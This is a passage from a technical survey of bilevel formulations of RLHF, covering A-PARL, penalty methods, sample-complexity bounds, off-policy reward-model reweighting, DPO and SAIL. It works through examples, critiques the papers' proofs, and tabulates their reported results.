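$$\phi(x)=\sum_c p(c;y^*(x))\,\ell_x(c).$$

The reward parameters $x$ appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Substituting $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ turns both into averages over sampled comparisons:

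$$\nabla\phi(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x\ell_x(c)\big]}_{\text{fitting term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_x(c)\,\nabla_x\log p(c;y^*(x))\big]}_{\text{data term}}.$$

The fitting term is the explicit gradient from earlier, and it is the gradient of ordinary reward-model training. The data term is the implicit gradient. It measures how a change in the reward changes the comparisons, and standard RLHF drops it. RLHF can succeed without the data term because the fitting term provides a useful gradient on its own, whereas in hyperparameter tuning the explicit gradient was zero.

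The probability of a comparison depends on the starting states, the environment's responses, the policy's actions, and the person's choice between the two trajectories. Of these, only the policy's actions change with $x$, so

$$\nabla_x\log p=\left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_0,\tau_1}\nabla_y\log\pi_y(a\mid s).$$

The matrix $dy^*/dx$ comes from the implicit formula, with minus the expected return (the average total reward) as the inner objective $g$.

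Gradient descent along the data term makes comparisons with above-average loss rarer. A comparison can have high loss because the reward model is wrong or because people disagree, and the data term steers the policy away from both kinds of comparison.

An example with two possible responses, A and B, shows the size of the two terms. Let the reward be $x$ for A and 0 for B, and suppose that people prefer A 90% of the time. The KL penalty has weight 1, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The optimal policy then gives A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is also how often the reward model predicts that people prefer A. Two responses sampled from this policy differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. When they are identical, the loss is $\log2\approx0.693$ for any $x$.

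The fitting term is $2p(1-p)(p-0.9)$. It is zero at $x\approx2.2$, where the reward model's prediction is correct, and the usual three-step procedure stops there. The data term there is $+0.053$, so gradient descent on $\phi$ keeps lowering $x$ until about $x=1.1$, where the two terms are $-0.056$ and $+0.056$. The reward model now predicts that people prefer A 75% of the time instead of the correct 90%, but the policy gives both responses more evenly, so fewer pairs contain two identical responses, between which the preference is unpredictable. Solving the bilevel problem exactly therefore makes this reward model less accurate, because of a fault in the outer objective and not in the method that minimises it.

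The data term is easier to justify when the reward model cannot be accurate everywhere. It then penalises a reward whose optimal policy reaches regions where the model predicts poorly, which the fitting term can't do.

### A-PARL and its experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, uses implicit differentiation. Each round has four steps:

1. Take $K$ policy-gradient steps on the current reward, which brings the policy close to $y^*(x)$.
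2. Sample pairs of trajectories from this policy and collect preferences between them.
3. Estimate both terms of the gradient. The data term needs the Hessian of the expected return and its mixed derivative in $x$ and $y$.
4. Update the reward parameters.

Under the convergence theorem, the average squared norm of the hypergradient falls like $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. In the proof, the number of policy steps rises by one each round, so 1,000 reward updates take about 500,000 policy updates. The theorem assumes that the inner problem has a unique optimum, that it satisfies the PL condition, and that the eigenvalues of its Hessian stay away from zero. It also assumes exact gradients and second derivatives. In practice these have to be estimated from sampled trajectories, so the result doesn't give the number of comparisons people would have to make.

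The paper's formula for the Hessian also omits a term. It averages the reward times the second derivative of the policy's log-probabilities, but the probabilities that weight this average also change with $y$. One example is a policy that chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 with equal probability, and whose only parameter is the log-odds of the better choice. The true second derivative of its expected return is 0, but the formula gives −0.125. The experiments used existing software to differentiate through training, so they may not have this error.

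Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots. In the Walker task, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm has to open a door or press a button whose position varies. Instead of human judges, a program compared trajectories by the task's true reward, with some human-like mistakes added. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods to solve a task. After 500,000 steps, its policy could open the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

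The comparison with SURF is weaker than the one with PEBBLE. SURF adds altered copies of the data and automatically generated labels, and Chakraborty and colleagues limited both, while acknowledging that more of them could improve SURF significantly. PEBBLE uses neither addition and had the same training settings. But none of the published curves shows A-PARL with only the data term removed. The implementation also used first-order approximations, so we can't tell how much of the data term it computed. Sample counts also leave out the extra computation that a hypergradient requires.

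### Why expected return is a difficult inner objective

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object to the assumptions behind implicit differentiation. The inner objective is negative expected return, which is not convex in the policy. As far as they know, it also doesn't satisfy the PL condition with one constant for all policies. Earlier work had proved only a version in which the constant depends on the policy.

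The two-response policy shows why. Drop the KL penalty, let A earn 1 and B earn 0, and let $y$ be the log-odds of A, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-y})$. The expected return is $p$, its derivative in $y$ is $p(1-p)$, and it falls short of the best return by $1-p$. The PL condition would require

$$p^2(1-p)\ge2\mu$$

for some positive $\mu$ and every $p$. The left side approaches zero when the policy almost always gives A, and also when it almost never does. In the second case the policy is far from optimal but the gradient is tiny, so training hardly progresses. There is also no best $y$, because a higher value always earns slightly more. The inner problem as PARL states it therefore has no solution for this policy.

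A KL or entropy penalty restores a unique optimum at a finite $y$. (*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions.) But the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes nearly certain, so the PL condition holds with a single constant only under a further assumption, such as a minimum probability for every action.

### Penalties for reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues use penalty methods instead. Their *value penalty* is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return, multiplied by $\lambda$. They prove that it works globally without a PL condition, assuming only that the outer objective $f$ is bounded. If $f$ stays between −1 and 1, $\lambda=200$ keeps the gap below 0.01 at a global solution of the penalised problem.

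For local solutions, they prove *gradient dominance*, which means that whenever a policy falls short of the best return, some permitted change to its action probabilities improves the return at a rate at least proportional to the shortfall. In the two-response example, the return is $p$, so its slope in $p$ is 1 everywhere. The flat regions appeared only because we wrote $p$ as a function of $y$. Language models also compute their probabilities from other parameters, so this guarantee doesn't carry over to them directly.

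With the value penalty, the gradient in the reward parameters is

$$\nabla_xf+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{y^*}}\big[\nabla_xR_x(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_y}\big[\nabla_xR_x(\tau)\big]\Big).$$

To estimate it, we sample trajectories from two policies and compare the average gradients of their rewards. The first policy is optimal for the current reward, while the second earns somewhat less reward but makes the comparisons easier to predict. The update lowers the reward for the first policy's behaviour and raises it for the second's, until the behaviour that is better for $f$ also has the highest reward.

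The estimate closely matches the data term. In the example with $x\approx2.2$ and $\lambda=10$, the optimal policy produces A with probability 0.9, and the second policy produces it with probability 0.8946. Ten times the difference is 0.054, compared with the exact value of 0.053.

Their *Bellman penalty* requires more knowledge of the inner problem, because we must first work out the return from taking each action now and behaving optimally afterwards. The penalty measures how far the policy's action probabilities fall short of the best choice given those values. With regularisation, the penalty is strongly convex in the probabilities, so the inner solution is unique. The necessary $\lambda$ grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted gap, compared with $1/\delta$ for the value penalty. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 instead of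 100. The two penalties are the same for a language model if we treat a whole response as one action, because there is no later behaviour to consider.

The algorithm, PBRL, first trains an approximately optimal policy for the current reward, then updates the reward and the second policy together. PBRL uses one step size for both updates, and the bound on the number of updates grows in proportion to $\lambda$. F2BA avoids this growth. Shen and colleagues tested PBRL in simulated games, preference learning and incentive design.

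### How many samples are needed

The theorems for A-PARL and PBRL don't bound the number of samples needed. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first such bound for continuous states and actions, like those of a robot, in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. Their penalty algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples to bring the average *squared* norm of the hypergradient below $\epsilon$. This corresponds to about $\epsilon^{-6}$ samples for the norm itself, which the rates in earlier sections use.

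Gaur and colleagues apply the same analysis to general bilevel problems and present $\epsilon^{-3}$ as an improvement on the $\epsilon^{-6}$ that Chen and colleagues proved under the PL condition. The two rates are equal, because $\epsilon$ bounds the squared norm in the first and the norm in the second. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* lists both as $\epsilon^{-3}$ on a common scale.

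For a squared norm of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 reward updates, each using batches of about 10,000 samples, or a million samples in total. In RLHF, every sample of the outer gradient contains a human comparison, and comparisons of an earlier policy's behaviour come from the wrong distribution, so the number of human labels grows at the same rate. The constants could change this total greatly, but a million is far more than the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

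The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The penalised inner objective satisfies the PL condition with the same constant for every small penalty on the return. As an earlier section explained, this forces all optimal policies to be equally good for $f$.
- The inner objectives have smooth second derivatives, although the algorithm never computes them.
- The policy gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability.
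- A neural network can approximate the long-term value of each action. Any error in this approximation stays in the bound however many samples we collect.
- The algorithm has unbiased estimates of the outer gradient, with limited noise.

Gaur and colleagues added small experiments on simulated robots as a proof of concept.

Most of these theories apply to a regularised inner problem, which differs slightly from the original one. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* adds an entropy bonus but gradually reduces it to zero. As the bonus shrinks, the best policy approaches the optimal policy with the most entropy. This selects an inner solution when several policies earn the same reward.

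Like PBRL, this is a penalty method with two policies, but it works in a single loop. Each policy has a *critic*, a running estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. At every iteration the algorithm samples one new step of behaviour from each policy, and it updates the critics and policies with larger step sizes than the reward.

The theoretical sample bound for solving the original problem is very high. With a fixed entropy bonus, the bound is $\epsilon^{-3}$ for a squared hypergradient norm of $\epsilon$, the same as Gaur and colleagues' bound. Shrinking the bonus to solve the original problem raises it to $\epsilon^{-10}$. Making the hypergradient ten times smaller then multiplies the bound by $10^{20}$, compared with $10^6$ for the fixed bonus.

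The proof also assumes that the Hessian of the return is invertible at every policy, which conflicts with its own setting, where each action in each state has its own score. Adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian always has a flat direction and is never invertible. Fixing one score in each state would remove this flat direction, but the curvature would still approach zero as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, so it would have no positive lower bound.

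### A test on a small language model

The same paper trains a language model to write tweets with positive sentiment, using PARL's outer objective. Both the language model and the reward model are four-layer transformers, which are tiny by current standards. A rule-based program scores the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1, and the text with the higher score counts as preferred.

The Partial SGD baseline is the closest to a test of the data term. It alternates between updating the reward model on fresh comparisons, using only the fitting term, and updating the policy. A second baseline is a single round of standard RLHF with a frozen reward model, and a third estimates the policy's response to the reward by finite differences.

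The penalty method reached more positive sentiment than all three. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* says it beat Partial SGD and standard RLHF because they ignore the link between the reward and the policy. Partial SGD also trains on current comparisons, so its weaker result is some evidence that the data term matters.

This is weak evidence, however. The results are curves without numbers. The penalty method also trains a second language model and samples from it at every iteration, so comparing the methods at equal iterations gives it more samples and computation than Partial SGD. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount. The experiment also sets the entropy bonus to zero and uses neural networks, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

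The paper also tests the algorithm on the ten-by-ten grid described in the first section, where $\phi$ can be computed exactly. There the single loop did better than a nested version, and a shrinking entropy bonus did better than either a large or a small fixed one. However, the grid task has no comparisons to predict, so these results support the optimiser but not the account of preference learning.

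Neither this test nor A-PARL's used real human judgements. Simulated judges make it possible to measure the true reward, but their preferences follow a known rule, whereas people can disagree or change their minds. (SAIL, which brings PARL's idea to larger language models, first merges the two levels into one.)

### Reweighting old comparisons

A simpler way to handle shifting data is to correct the fitting term and leave out the data term. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the original comparisons and gives more weight to those the current policy would be more likely to produce. This requires no hypergradient or new labels.

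Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that generated the original responses and $\pi_i$ the current one. A comparison between responses $a$ and $a'$ to a prompt $s$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\pi_i(a'\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\pi_1(a'\mid s)}.$$

If the current policy gives one response three times as often as the original policy did, and the other twice as often, the weight is 3 × 2 = 6. In expectation, training on the weighted comparisons is the same as training on new ones from the current policy. The correction matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and the best approximation for one set of responses may be poor for another. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited data from the original policy would be enough.

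The method, OCRM, trains the policy for a while, refits the reward model with new weights, and repeats. At each refit, it also moves the reference policy for the KL penalty to the current policy, and resets the optimiser and the network that predicts future reward.

The weights worked as intended in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward model with only four hidden units. Refitting after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

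Ackermann and colleagues then tested OCRM on summarising online posts and on a chatbot task with short answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, both for labelling the comparisons and for the final evaluation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this reward model rated the trained policy's answer above a reference answer. The other methods include DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model; WPO, a weighted version of DPO; and RLP, which refits the reward model on automatically labelled samples from the current policy.

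| Model and task | Standard RLHF | Best other rival | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% (RLP) | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 77.1% (WPO) | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 64.8% (DPO) | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 71.5% (WPO) | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 23.6% (RLP) | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 67.6% (DPO) | 69.5% |

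The gains on summaries are large. Standard RLHF and three-round OCRM both trained on 300,000 samples, so OCRM's advantage doesn't come from more reinforcement learning, although it uses extra computation to refit the reward model. The first row averages three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for standard RLHF and 1.7 for OCRM. The other rows have one seed each, so the small differences on the chatbot task are uncertain. In a further test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the earlier judge for both labelling and evaluation, and OCRM won 70.4% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 57.0% for standard RLHF.

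It is less clear whether the reweighting caused the improvement. For long responses, the weights become extreme. If every token of two 50-token responses is 20% more likely under the current policy, each response is about 9,100 times as likely, and the weight of the pair is about 83 million. A few such pairs would dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 in all their language-model experiments. This turns 83 million into about 1.02, so the reward model trains on almost the same data as before.

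They also measured how much each change contributes, using the 1-billion-parameter model and a single seed:

| Method | Preferred to the reference summary |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| With resets only | 60.0% |
| With the moving KL reference only | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that three rounds of OCRM gained. This change lets the policy move further from its starting point and does not require correcting the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty also improved standard RLHF, but by less than OCRM did.

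That leaves about four points for the refitted reward model and any interaction with the resets. This comes from one run, and results on this task vary by two or three points between seeds. Stronger weighting didn't help consistently. In another set of runs, the success rate was 74.3% with a power of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. A run with a power of zero, which refits the reward model without weighting, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the weights.

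Refitting the reward model after every 100,000 samples also worked better than refitting it after every 50,000 or 25,000, although in theory it should be refitted after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that frequent refitting hurts because each reset leaves the network that predicts future reward inaccurate for a while.

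## When can the two levels be merged into one?

We can merge the two levels when the inner solution is invertible, meaning that for any $y$ we can find the $x$ that makes training produce it. We then optimise the outer objective over $y$ directly and compute $x$ afterwards, without a hypergradient. In the one-parameter penalty example from the start, $y^*(x)=1/(1+x)$, so $x=1/y-1$. The outer objective $\tfrac12(y-\tfrac12)^2$ is smallest at $y=0.5$, which gives $x=1$, as before. Most training problems have no formula for $x$ in terms of $y$, but the KL-penalised inner problem in RLHF does.

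### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt $s$, the inner problem chooses the response probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

If the policy can take any probabilities, the solution is

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a')/\beta}.$$

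The *normaliser* $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(s)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the only optimum.

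Suppose two responses, A and B, have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0, and let $\beta=1$. Then $Z=0.5e+0.5\approx1.859$, and the best policy gives A with probability $0.5e/1.859\approx0.731$ and B with probability 0.269. With rewards of 11 and 10 the probabilities are the same, because the extra factor of $e^{10}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z$ and cancels.

This formula is older than its use in language models, but $Z(s)$ made it hard to apply. It is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ responses of 50 tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by noticing that comparisons don't depend on $Z(s)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(s)$ cancels:

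$$P(a_1\text{ preferred to }a_2\mid s)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid s)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. In the example, the two logarithms are 0.380 and −0.620. Their difference is 1, the original reward gap.

### DPO: merging on fixed data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the training method that follows from this. Define the *implicit reward* of a policy as

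$$\hat r_y(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_y(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

In each comparison, let $w$ be the response people preferred and $l$ the one they rejected. DPO fits the policy to a fixed dataset $\mathcal D$ as if it were a reward model:

$$\min_y\;-\mathbb{E}_{(s,w,l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_y(s,w)-\hat r_y(s,l)\big)\big].$$

For one comparison, the gradient of this loss is

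$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_y(s,l)-\hat r_y(s,w)\big)\big[\nabla_y\log\pi_y(w\mid s)-\nabla_y\log\pi_y(l\mid s)\big].$$

A descent step therefore raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. At the start of training, $\pi_y=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that models can degenerate without this weighting.

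In the DPO paper's tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and responding in dialogue. It also needs no sampling during training. However, DPO replaces only a single round of RLHF, and a single round is not a bilevel problem.

### SAIL: merging on policy-dependent data

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, apply the same substitution when the comparisons come from the current policy. They start from PARL's bilevel problem, with a KL penalty added to the inner level. Replacing the reward with the implicit reward leaves a single problem in the policy parameters:

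$$\max_y\;J(y)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a_1,a_2\sim\pi_y}\big[F_y(s,w,l)\big],\qquad F_y(s,w,l)=\log\sigma\big(\hat r_y(s,w)-\hat r_y(s,l)\big).$$

This is the DPO objective with one change, which is that the policy in training also generates the responses. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[F_y\,\big(\nabla_y\log\pi_y(w\mid s)+\nabla_y\log\pi_y(l\mid s)\big)\big]}_{T_1}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_yF_y\big]}_{T_2}.$$

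$T_2$ is the DPO gradient on fresh comparisons and corresponds to the fitting term from the previous section. $T_1$ corresponds to the data term and accounts for the policy's influence on which pairs people compare. (The paper prints the gradient for $w$ twice in $T_1$; the second should be the gradient for $l$.) Neither term contains a Hessian, and unlike a penalty method, this approach doesn't require training a second policy.

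$F_y$ is the negative of the comparison loss, so $T_1$, like the data term, makes badly predicted pairs rarer. Ding and colleagues interpret $T_1$ as encouraging the policy to explore by generating diverse pairs, but it rewards diversity only where diversity makes the comparison easier to predict.

Merging makes the bilevel problem easier to solve without changing its answer. In the previous section's example, where people prefer A 90% of the time, the log-odds of the policy equal the reward gap $x$, so SAIL's objective is the previous objective with the opposite sign. At the optimum, the policy chooses A with probability 0.75, while DPO on a fixed set of A–B comparisons gives 0.9. SAIL therefore still has the incentive that policy-dependent data create.

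Fresh comparisons also need labels. When no person or reward model is available, Ding and colleagues let the policy label some pairs itself, choosing the preferred response with the probability that its implicit reward predicts. If a share $\lambda$ of the labels come from the policy, the labels also depend on $y$, which adds a third term:

$$T_3=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_y\nabla_yF_y\big],$$

averaged over the policy's own labels. On these labels $T_2$ averages to zero, because a model's predictions already match labels drawn from those same predictions. $T_3$ then pushes each preference further in the direction it already leans. If the policy predicts that A wins 73% of the time, $T_3$ raises that figure whether or not people agree.

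### What the reduction needs

The formula for the reward depends on the penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) points out that the normaliser doesn't cancel in the same way for other divergences. Suppose we replace the KL divergence with half the squared deviation of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from 1, averaged over the reference policy. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, $\beta=1$ and the reward gap is $\delta$, the best policy gives the better response with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac\delta4$, up to a maximum of 1. We can still recover $\delta$ from the policy when the gap is below 2, using a different formula, but all larger gaps give the same policy, so we can't tell them apart. With no penalty, as in PARL's original inner problem, any positive gap gives the same policy. The cancellation also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and Ding and colleagues leave other models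 of preference to future work.

The inner problem must also be *solved exactly*, because the formula holds only at the optimum. If the reward gap is 1 but training stops when the policy gives the better response 60% of the time, the implicit reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. SAIL has no separate inner training that could stop early. But if a developer keeps the reward and trains another policy on it for a limited time, that is a different bilevel problem, which SAIL doesn't solve.

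Finally, the policy class must be able to *represent the solution*. The derivation allows any probability distribution over responses, but a language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so each response has probability 1/3.

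Suppose that almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, and that $\beta=1$. DPO matches their reward gap of 1 by setting $\theta$ to about 1. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one. RLHF with the true reward goes the other way, to about $\theta=-1$:

| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
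| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. A policy that could set all three probabilities freely would fit every comparison, however rare. A restricted policy can't fit them all, so the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Gopalan and colleagues reduce the problem by adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss, so that the implicit reward can take values the policy alone can't produce.

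The same restriction affects SAIL's reduction. The best policy for the true rewards has $\theta=-1$, but its implicit rewards are −1, 1 and 0. Under these rewards, people would prefer the first response to the third 27% of the time, but the true figure is 73%. The merged problem excludes the better solution, which pairs this policy with the true reward, because it can only pair a policy with its own implicit reward. The bilevel problem allows that pairing.

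*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF, DPO and online DPO under unlimited data and exact optimisation. *Online DPO* trains on fresh samples from a changing policy but treats them as fixed when it computes the gradient, so it has $T_2$ without $T_1$. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy class can't represent the best policy, RLHF is at least as good as either form of DPO and sometimes strictly better. Fresh samples don't always let DPO match RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed for online DPO. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage. If both are too weak in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

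These predictions were tested on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Freezing the first half of the policy's layers made RLHF perform better than online DPO, while weakening the reward model instead made online DPO perform better.

Merging can also require more data when all three conditions hold. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas the policy must account at every token for how the rest of the response might turn out. In a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the first token's reward, Shi and colleagues prove that a suitable reward estimator has an error of order $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons, compared with $d/n$ for DPO. If $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

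### SAIL's experiments

Ding and colleagues tested three variants, which differ in where the added comparisons come from. All three take prompts from the dataset and mix the added comparisons with ordinary DPO data:

- DDP keeps the dataset's responses but lets the policy relabel some pairs, and adds $T_3$.
- DPP generates responses with the policy and lets it label them, and adds $T_1$ and $T_3$.
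- DPR generates responses with the policy and labels them with a separate reward model, and adds $T_1$.

The first experiments trained Qwen1.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with about half a billion parameters, on 10,000 examples about helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses against the ones people had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the best result for each variant relative to DPO. The reward margin measures how strongly the implicit reward separates preferred from rejected responses on held-out comparisons.

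| Variant | Win-rate gain (points) | Gain in reward-model score | Gain in reward margin | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 12% |
| DPP | 11.6 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 86% |
| DPR | 11.4 | 6.3 | 0.03 | 189% |

We would expect DDP's large margin and small win-rate gain if $T_3$ mainly makes the policy more confident in its existing preferences. DPR has the highest reward-model score, but it was trained with the same reward models that produced that score. In GPT-4's judgements, it was no better than DPP, which needed no reward model. DPP became unstable or performed worse when more than about 0.3 of the data came from the new distribution, or when the added gradient's weight was above 0.4.

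Ding and colleagues then used these settings on two 2024 models already tuned to follow instructions, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 Turbo scores the answers out of 10.

| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
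| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

DPP and DPR raised the win rate over DPO by 8 to 13 points. The MT-Bench results are mixed. DDP left both models slightly below their starting scores, and on Llama-3 it also had a lower win rate than DPO. DPR scored below DPO on Phi-3. Even DPP, which gave Phi-3 its best average, lowered the model's second-turn score from 8.51 to 7.93. Most of these differences are small for an 80-question test, so the win rates are the stronger evidence.

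The choice of baseline makes the gains hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues compared SAIL mainly with plain DPO, because iterative DPO and standard reinforcement learning take much more computation. But plain DPO never trains on fresh responses, so DPP and DPR could outperform it just by training on them, even if $T_1$ contributes nothing. Online DPO with the same number of fresh responses would be a better comparison, since it leaves out only the terms that the bilevel formulation adds.

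The paper's sample code also computes $T_1$ incorrectly, dividing $F_y$ by the log-probability of the response. Both are negative, so the result is positive, and the update makes responses from badly predicted pairs more likely instead of less likely. If the experiments used this code, the improvement must have come from something other than $T_1$.

### When the source of preferences is faulty

SAIL assumes that the labels reflect the preferences we care about. Annotators may favour long answers, for example, and a policy that generates its own training data can amplify this error. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that each preference probability could be wrong by up to $\rho$ in either direction, and minimise the loss under the worst such errors.

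This worst case has a simple formula. For one pair, the expected loss is linear in the probability that people prefer the first response, so the worst error is always the full $\rho$ in one direction. The losses under the two possible labels differ by exactly the gap in implicit reward, which gives

$$L_{\text{robust}}(y)=L_{\text{SAIL}}(y)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a_1,a_2\sim\pi_y}\big|\hat r_y(s,a_1)-\hat r_y(s,a_2)\big|,$$

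where $L_{\text{SAIL}}=-J$. The added penalty discourages strong preferences of any kind. It is zero at the reference policy, which has no implicit preferences.

Li and colleagues also prove a convergence rate, which covers ordinary SAIL as the case $\rho=0$. About $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples are enough to bring the gradient norm of a smoothed version of the objective below $\epsilon$, whereas Gaur and colleagues' bound for bilevel reinforcement learning requires about $\epsilon^{-6}$. But the proof assumes that SAIL's loss is smooth, and it covers only policies with a finite set of responses and log-probabilities that are linear in fixed features, up to the normaliser.

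The experiment used a policy with seven parameters that chose among 12 fixed responses to each prompt. With preference errors of up to 0.075, the robust method reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and did better than SAIL on all ten random seeds. But it achieved this robustness by learning almost nothing. A policy that never moves from the reference has a loss of $\log2\approx0.6931$ under any labels, and the robust policy had almost exactly this loss. Its average log-ratio gap between responses had also fallen from 0.49 to 0.0025. A tuned KL penalty did about as well, with a worst-case loss of 0.6933. Li and colleagues had to set $\rho$ to a fortieth of the actual error to keep the true reward within 0.001 of ordinary SAIL's.

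### Ranking whole lists

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the reduction from pairs to ranked lists. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\succ\dots\succ a_K\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(s,a_i)}}{\sum_{j\ge i}e^{r(s,a_j)}}.$$

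All the responses answer the same prompt, so writing $r$ in terms of the policy multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same power of $Z(s)$, which cancels at every stage. With two responses, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

To allow for unreliable rankings, the objective gives weight $1-\rho$ to the loss on the observed ranking and weight $\rho$ to the loss on the worst possible ranking. The worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so one sort finds it, without a search through the more than 3.6 million possible rankings of, for example, ten responses.

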